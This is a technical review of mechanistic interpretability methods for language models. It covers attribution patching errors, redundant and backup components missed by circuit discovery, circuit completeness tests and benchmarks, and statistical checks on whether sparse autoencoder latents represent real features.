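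A version that needs less compute moves all components together, so a few passes cover the whole model. Its scores measure each component's contribution while all the others are changing too. It therefore would not estimate the effect of patching L4H11 alone, but it can be more useful for building a circuit, where many components change at once. On a benchmark that measures how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers, the joint version did better than the five-step correction on Gemma-2-2B's IOI task but worse in the other five of the six settings.

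RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradients with other propagation rules to produce more faithful circuits. GIM changes the backward pass through the softmax to remove a term that tends to make scores too low. It also aims for faithful connections within a circuit. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, GIM's results depend on the measure. Across all attention heads of Pythia-410M, it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. On the five most important components in GPT-2's IOI task, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching, and it found fewer of the true top five heads. GIM's circuit results are therefore not a good reason to choose it for finding heads with large individual effects.

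The paper's comparison with AtP\* is also hard to interpret. The researchers wrote their own implementation, and their description of GradDrop differs from Kramár and colleagues'. They applied AtP\* to the outputs of attention heads, but its attention fix is designed for keys and queries.

All of these methods, including exact patching, can give a component a low score if backup components compensate when it is patched. Estimating individual effects more accurately does not solve this problem.

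### Dividing a measurement budget

Measuring the top-ranked components exactly confirms which high scores are right. Measuring randomly drawn components shows what the ranking missed and provides the errors needed for a correction like Guided-AP's. The best way to divide measurements between the two groups depends on which of these results the researcher needs.

To lower the average error, it is reasonable to use about a quarter of the measurements for random draws. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B with 256 measurements, error on IOI fell by 17.0% with 16 random draws, 18.2% with 32, 18.0% with 64 and 15.8% with 128. The other tasks showed a similar pattern. Drawing equally from groups of high and low estimates worked about as well as drawing from all components with equal probability.

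A random sample this small is unlikely to find a particular missed component, so it is useful mainly as a warning. If a researcher measures the 192 top-ranked neurons in a Gemma-2-9B layer, 14,144 remain, and 64 random draws have about a 0.5% chance of including any particular one. Even if none of the 64 has an effect above the cut-off, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of remaining neurons above it is about 4.6%, or roughly 650 neurons. The researcher can report that limit as a bound on the number of misses if every remaining neuron was equally likely to be drawn.

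Some of the measurements should therefore go to components that are more likely to be misses. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads whose activations change a lot between the prompts. The two forward passes already give the size of this change, so listing the components with a large change and a small estimate takes no extra model runs. With 256 measurements, a researcher might use 128 on the top of the ranking, 64 on this list and 64 on random draws. Neither paper tests this split, so it is only a starting point.

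The researcher should test the randomly drawn neurons first, because their results can change the plan. In a layer of this size, each of the 64 draws represents about 220 neurons. If even one has an effect above the cut-off, the ranking has probably missed many more, and the researcher should move most of the remaining budget from the top of the ranking to the random-subset test, which covers many components in each run.

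## Finding what a circuit leaves out

Even exact patching can give an important component a score of zero, because a component's effect depends on what the other components do.

Suppose the output is the larger of two components, A and B, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt. On the clean prompt, replacing only one component with 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is still 1. Replacing both lowers the output to 0. On the contrasting prompt, the output starts at 0, and setting either component to its clean value raises it to 1.

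Researchers use "noising" to mean removal on the clean prompt and "denoising" to mean restoration on the contrasting prompt. The table compares this example with two others that use the same components.

| Output | Removing one | Removing both | Restoring one | Restoring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller of A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of A and B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

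*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. Most circuit-discovery methods use noising, which finds AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. A method that removes components one after another without restoring them keeps one side of an OR gate, and the order of removal determines which side. A method that scores each component with all the others in place finds neither side.

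Removing components in pairs would reveal this OR gate, but finding three interchangeable components would require removing all three together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Chen and colleagues avoid this search by running each discovery method with both noising and denoising. They label a connection OR if only denoising finds it, AND if only noising finds it, and ADDER if both do. On the IOI task, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

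The labels depend on where the researcher cuts off each ranking. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Real components may also fall between the three types. If A is 1 and B is 0.6 in the first example, removing A lowers the output by 0.4, although A alone can produce the whole output.

### How much the direction of patching matters

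Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two exact measurements differ by an interaction effect:

$$\text{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{removed}} + Y_{\text{contrast}}$$

Here $Y_{\text{restored}}$ is the output on the contrasting prompt with one component restored, and $Y_{\text{removed}}$ is the output on the clean prompt with that component removed. The removal effect equals the restoration effect plus INT. When the output is the larger of A and B, INT is $1-1-1+0=-1$, which cancels the restoration effect of 1. INT is +1 when the output is the smaller of A and B, and zero when it is their sum.

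For smooth networks, they also prove a bound:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component between prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ is the rest of the network's response. The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts produce similar activations. In GPT-2 small, the two directions ranked attention heads almost identically on a subject-verb agreement task where the prompts differ by one word (a rank correlation of 0.996). On IOI with three unrelated names in the contrasting prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

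Denoising alone would miss other components. On IOI, heads that detect repeated names scored close to zero under denoising because their output has no effect unless other heads are active too. Researchers should therefore measure the effects of both noising and denoising, and look closely at any component that scores high on only one.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing components and restoring them can both miss a component that becomes active only when another one fails. Suppose the output is A + B. On the clean prompt, A is 1 and B is 0, but B becomes 1 if A is removed. Removing A therefore leaves the output at 1, and removing B alone changes nothing. On the contrasting prompt, restoring A raises the output to 1, but restoring B to its clean value of 0 has no effect. B's effect appears only when the researcher removes A and then B.

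Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across this behaviour while studying IOI in GPT-2 small. They had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output. To check for others, they removed all three at once. The logit difference (the score of the correct name minus that of the other name) fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. They repeated the search on the altered model, found heads that had taken over, and added the eight with the largest direct effects to their circuit as backup name movers. They suggested that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, which disables random units during training, but did not test this.

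In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that removing a layer can cause later layers to compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that some of this compensation, also called self-repair, comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the remaining activations after a removal. A component can therefore appear to compensate even when its own computation has not changed.

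The backups in GPT-2 small are partly active even on normal inputs. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the backups as a group had an effect of 0.74, compared with only 0.14 for removing the original name movers. A ranking by removal effect would therefore put the backups above the heads they back up. When the researchers held varying sets of later heads at their clean values so that those heads could not compensate, the effect rose to 1.16 for the name movers and fell to 0.60 for the backups. This method works for backups that switch on after a failure, but it would not help when the output is the larger of A and B, because holding B at its clean value of 1 still hides A's effect.

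### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when the researcher disables everything outside it, and complete if nothing relevant lies outside it. When the output is the larger of A and B, a circuit containing only A or only B is perfectly faithful but incomplete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives redundancy as one reason a recovered circuit may not be the only valid one.

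Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing the results:

$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the model and $K$ is any set of components in the circuit. If the circuit contains only A, then after A is removed from both, the circuit outputs 0 and the model outputs 1. The difference of 1 shows that the circuit is missing a component.

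Wang and colleagues found a circuit that passes the first test and fails the second. The model's average logit difference was 3.56. A simple circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of this, while the final 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. But when they removed whole classes of heads, such as the name movers, from both the model and the simple circuit, the model performed much better. The 26-head circuit passed this check but failed a harder one, in which a greedy search for the worst set $K$ found differences between the model and the circuit of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

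Testing every $K$ is impossible for a circuit of this size, so some later studies remove the whole circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears. A circuit can pass that test while missing an essential part. For example, if the output is the smaller of A and B, removing A alone destroys the behaviour, but A cannot produce it without B. Chen and colleagues found that removing circuits discovered in both directions did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, as we would expect if the extra connections were backups.

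### Searching for the missing components

If a researcher already knows part of a circuit, the most direct search is to remove that part and measure every other component again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, score each component by how much its effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S\ \text{removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S\ \text{present})$$

where $S$ is the known part and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output distribution. In the example with a dormant backup, B's effect grows from 0 to 1. The subtraction matters because a component that is equally important in both conditions is not a backup. The search takes about two runs per component and no gradients.

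With the three name movers as $S$, this score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best score computed on the intact model reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUC of only about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads. There were still false alarms near the top of the ranking, where the average precision was 0.557. (A random ranking would score about 0.06, since only 8 of the 141 candidates were backups.)

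For the removal of the name movers, a circuit without backups had an incompleteness score of 0.47. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it to 0.24, but a simpler ranking, by each head's effect after the removal, lowered it to 0.18 while recovering fewer of the known backups. A low incompleteness score for one removal therefore does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Evidence beyond IOI is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their score with a separate measure of repair in 12 tests involving four groups of heads. The rank correlation was positive in 11 tests, but averaged only 0.12.

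This search requires a known starting set. *Slaying the Hydra* instead learns which sets to remove. Its method, JuntaLearner, repeatedly draws sets of heads, patches each set together, and makes heads more likely to be drawn if their sets had large effects. It begins with large sets, to expose joint effects, and gradually shrinks them. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, also learn a ranking, but they patch the components outside the circuit, which trains for faithfulness. (The name refers to nested circuits, and the method is separate from Matryoshka SAEs.)

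The table gives averages over 15 combinations of model and task. Specificity is the damage that removing the circuit does to its own task, minus the average damage to other tasks. All three scores give more weight to small circuits and no credit for values above 1.

| Ranking method | Effect of removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
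| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The scores in the top row are optimistic because they use the best settings for each task and measure. With one setting per model, learning from sets was hardly better than exact patching of single heads. Its clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. There it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was slower than exact patching.

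Another check is to remove the circuit and run the discovery method again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models and found almost no backup circuit, but noted that a more widely distributed backup could remain. The check can also miss a backup because the backup may depend on earlier parts of the circuit that was removed. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers receive input from heads that also feed the original name movers, so removing the entire original circuit would disable the backups too. Removing one functional group at a time avoids this problem.

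### Error nodes and unexplained attention

Circuits can also consist of SAE latents, and these circuits have gaps wherever the dictionary does. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues keep error nodes, which represent the SAE's residual, alongside the latents.

If $g$ is the gradient of the output metric, the estimated effect of changing an activation from $h$ to $h'$ splits exactly into two parts:

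$$g\cdot(h'-h)=\sum_i (z'_i-z_i)\,g\cdot d_i + g\cdot(e'-e)$$

The sum is the latents' contribution, and the last term is the error node's. The error node's share of the effect can be much larger than its share of the activation. Suppose the latents account for a change of $(3,0)$, the error for a change of $(0,1)$, and the gradient is $(0.2,1)$. The error makes up 10% of the squared change but about 63% of the total effect (1.0 of 1.6).

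A circuit that keeps its error nodes can therefore be faithful even if its latents explain little. To find out how much the circuit relies on its error nodes, a researcher can measure faithfulness twice, first with the error nodes at their clean values and then with their values from the contrasting prompt. A large drop in faithfulness means that much of the computation runs through the error nodes, which the latents do not describe.

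Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, trace the path from a prompt's tokens to the model's output through individual latents. They use error nodes and transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output from its input. The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to that token. In IOI, several heads work mainly by steering the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. A graph could show "Mary" reaching the output and still leave out the heads that prevented the model from choosing "John". No error node represents this gap, so a small error share does not rule it out.

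### Tests on benchmark circuits

Measuring recall requires a circuit that is known in advance. InterpBench provides partly synthetic models along with the computation each is supposed to perform. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses these computations as reference circuits and points out that a list of components is not enough to identify a circuit, because two circuits can connect the same components differently. Researchers should therefore calculate recall over connections as well as components.

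High recall on such models may not carry over to language models, because the artificial models often have no redundancy for a method to miss. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the 129 programs in InterpBench's repository that a compiler had translated directly into transformer weights, and found no measurable interaction effects in 99 of them. The compiler stores each variable in a subspace perpendicular to the others, so most effects add together. InterpBench's trained models may have more interactions than the compiled ones.

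The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) scores faithfulness instead of recall because it uses real language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. For each of 12 combinations of model and task, it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components, and takes the area under the curve. Arora and colleagues report that Matryoshka attribution leads the public ranking with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

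Faithfulness is 1 when a circuit matches the model's logit difference, but it can go far higher, so a score of 5.6 does not mean that these circuits are better than a perfect one. A circuit with a logit difference of zero at half of the sizes and three times the model's at the other half would score about 1.5 without ever matching the model. A circuit can also exceed 1 by leaving out components that work against the correct answer, such as the "negative name movers" in GPT-2 small, so a score above 1 can be a sign that the circuit is incomplete.

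MIB also has a measure that penalises deviations from 1 in either direction. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it to compare JuntaLearner's circuits with the Matryoshka attribution circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. The average deviation was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution.

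## Checking that a recovered feature is real

Searching harder for missed features also produces more false ones. Relevant latents are rare, so even a small rise in the false-positive rate (the share of irrelevant latents that a search selects) adds many false finds. Suppose 50 of an SAE's 32,768 latents are relevant to some behaviour:

| | Strict search | Looser search |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
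| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| True latents found | 30 | 45 |
| False latents found | 33 | 327 |
| Precision | 48% | 12% |

The looser search finds 15 more true latents and about 294 more false ones, or roughly 20 false latents for each extra true one.

The looser search can still be the better choice if the researcher tests everything it finds. A follow-up test that passes 90% of true latents and 5% of false ones would leave about 41 true and 16 false. Recall would be 81% and precision 71%, both higher than in the strict search. A second test with the same error rates would leave about one false latent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Using different kinds of tests therefore helps, starting with the ones that take the least effort.

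### New examples and hard negatives

The easiest test is to run the latent on labelled text that wasn't used to find it. The examples should include hard negatives, which resemble the positives but lack the concept. For a latent that supposedly detects medical diagnoses, a hard negative might be a news story about hospital funding. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a description as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as stronger evidence if it holds up against hard negatives and counterexamples. They add that the controls depend on the claim. For example, replacing "walked" with another past-tense verb should not stop a past-tense latent from firing, but it may stop a latent for the word "walked".

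Testing a latent for a rare concept requires many negative examples. If the latent fires on none of 300 negatives, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is still 1%. If the concept occurs on one token in 10,000, a 1% rate would mean about 100 false firings for every correct one. Reading a random sample of the latent's firings on ordinary text gives a more direct estimate of its precision.

A close match between directions does not replace this test. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and the network represented 22 of them well. Bal matched each of these 22 to its nearest latent by absolute cosine, then tested that latent on 500 inputs containing only that feature. In a well-trained TopK SAE, all 22 features had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.9, but two of those latents (9%) never fired.

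In a deliberately poor SAE, the matched latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features. The paper's abstract describes these 17 (77%) as passing the 0.9 threshold, but the full text reports that only one did. After Bal retrained both SAEs with a more reproducible procedure, 18 features passed in the poor SAE, and the matched latents for 3 of them never fired. The good SAE again had 2 such latents out of 22.

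All five silent matches came from pairs of features that the network had stored in opposite directions. One latent lay along each shared axis, so absolute cosine counted it as a match for both features. But a latent's strength cannot be negative, so it fired for only one of them. Setting the latent to zero did not affect the other feature, although pushing the activation backwards along the latent's direction produced that feature in the output. Keeping the sign of the cosine would have ruled out these matches.

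Bal also examined a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a latent above a lowered threshold of 0.5. One of those seven latents never fired, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Another problem was that one latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Before accepting a match, a researcher should check whether the same latent also matches unrelated concepts.

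### Knockoffs

When a researcher tests thousands of latents against the same labels, some will fit by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that are false. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the latents that preserve their correlations with one another but are generated without using the labels. Swapping any latent with its copy should leave the joint distribution of latents and copies unchanged.

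A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together. If $\beta_j$ is its weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy, the latent's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A latent that adds nothing to what the other latents reveal about the label is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. Write $N_+(t)$ for the number of latents that score $t$ or more, and $N_-(t)$ for the number that score $-t$ or less. The method selects every latent that scores at least $\tau$, the smallest $t$ that satisfies

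$$1+N_-(t)\le q\,N_+(t)$$

where $q$ is the permitted false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of the 512 latents with the highest average activation, the method selected 129 at $q=0.1$. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored as far below zero as the selected latents scored above it. The guarantee allows an average of about 13 false latents among the 129, but only if the copies are accurate. Enkhbayar generated them as if latent strengths followed a normal distribution, whereas real latent strengths are often exactly zero and never negative.

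Enkhbayar selects 129 of the 512 tested latents and concludes that about 25% carry information about sentiment and the other 75% do not. The method can't support the second claim, because it limits false selections without guaranteeing any level of recall. If 116 of the 129 selections are correct, recall would be 77% with 150 relevant latents and 29% with 400. The method can also miss a relevant latent because another latent carries the same information.

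The method provides even less information about the 32,256 latents it never tested. Enkhbayar acknowledges that ranking by average activation tends to exclude latents for rare features. A feature with no latent cannot appear in the results.

### Controls of equal size

Even a latent that reliably tracks a concept may have little effect on the output. In an example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that ranked first by a measure of association barely changed this probability. Zeroing the latent that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was a quarter as large. They chose this example afterwards to illustrate the point, but their wider results agree with it. Across four models and SAEs, gradients predicted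 the direction of a latent's effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17 to 35%. The probe scored below 50% probably because it read only the last token and so predicted no change for latents that fire only on earlier ones.

The researcher therefore has to edit the latent and measure the output. But any large enough change to an activation can affect the output, so the edit should be compared with a control of equal size. If zeroing the latent moves the activation by a distance $s$, the simplest control moves it by $s$ in a random direction. Repeating this with many random directions shows how much a change of that size typically affects the output.

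This control is easy to beat, because models respond little to most random directions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a stricter control for groups of latents. It removes a comparison group of other latents, built by adding them in random order until their combined contribution has about the same length as that of the latents under test.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) derived steering directions from contrasting examples and compared them with three kinds of control: directions of the same length, directions derived from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. This shows that the effect depends on the direction, but the paper notes that it does not mean the direction is the model's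 unique representation of the behaviour.

### Keeping the SAE error in place

The edit should add only the decoded change in latent strengths to the activation, $h' = h + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they patched latents. Replacing the activation with a reconstruction from the edited strengths also deletes the residual $e$, so the measured effect combines the edit with the SAE's reconstruction error.

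Suppose the unedited reconstruction lowers the log probability of the correct answer by 0.30, and zeroing one latent in it brings the total drop to 0.35. Attributing the whole 0.35 to the latent would give it seven times its apparent effect of 0.05. Subtracting the 0.30 is better, but it still measures the latent's effect in a damaged activation, and the model may respond differently to that than to the original. This is especially serious when searching for missed features, because the residual that the reconstruction leaves out may contain some of them.

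The formula also provides a simple check on the code. If the strengths do not change, the activation and the output should not change either.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that even when the residual is kept, the edited activation may not be one the model would normally produce. They suggest setting the latent's strength to a value that occurs on real text, and also measuring effects on unrelated outputs.

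Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding a clear effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that zeroing a single latent often changes nothing because other latents carry the same information, or because the model can recover it from another token. The paper instead steers in both directions along the latent, but notes that this can push activations outside their normal range.

### Agreement between training runs

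A researcher can also retrain the SAE from different random starting weights and check whether the latent reappears. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired latents one to one between runs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

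Many of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on an automated test, even though its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single run probably misses some interpretable features. Agreement between runs was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, and it fell as dictionaries grew.

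*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured recurrence more precisely by training 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10%, the unstable latents, reappeared in at most 5%. Training on 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones and responded more to word fragments. Removing them did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

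The unstable latents changed direction between runs but occupied much the same subspace each time. An experiment with planted features suggests why. Eighty features had unrestricted directions in 32 dimensions, and twenty more shared a single plane. Latents for the eighty returned in nearly every run, but those for the twenty returned only about a quarter of the time because different runs divided the plane differently. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it causes all instability in language models. In GPT-2, the unstable latents' subspace was much less restrictive than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the activations.

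Too little training data also reduces agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with versions trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of latents that count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, 16,384 latents | ReLU, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
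| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the full-data versions, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a run has had enough data to reproduce its latents. Some matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, runs that started from different weights would probably agree even less.

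### Noise or a feature the other run missed

A latent that appears in only one run may be noise, or it may represent a real feature that the other run missed. The strongest evidence for noise comes from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of their latents recurred across runs, yet automated interpretability scores could still be high, so a convincing description is not enough to show that a latent that fails to recur is real. The small effect of unstable latents on predictions is also consistent with noise, but a latent for a rare feature would have a small average effect too.

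A latent's absence from one other run is only weak evidence that it is noise. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of learning a rare feature, while a noise latent never recurs. The real feature would be missing from a second run 80% of the time, so its absence there barely favours noise. It would be missing from all of eight other runs about 17% of the time, so that result would favour noise by a factor of six. Keeping only the latents that recur would therefore discard many of the rare features the search was meant to find.

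Recurrence doesn't prove that a latent is correct either. The training loss rewards absorption in every run, so a merged latent can recur reliably. Two latents with similar directions may also affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effect on the output.

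A third possibility, suggested by the experiment with the plane, is that both runs captured the same information but divided it differently. Leask and colleagues' stitching method can help check this. If inserting the unmatched latent into the other run's SAE does not lower the error on new inputs where the latent fires, that SAE probably already represents most of that part of the activation with different latents. If the error falls by more than it does for control directions of the same strength, the other run left something out. The latent must still pass the tests on labelled examples and the output before the researcher can count it as a missed feature.
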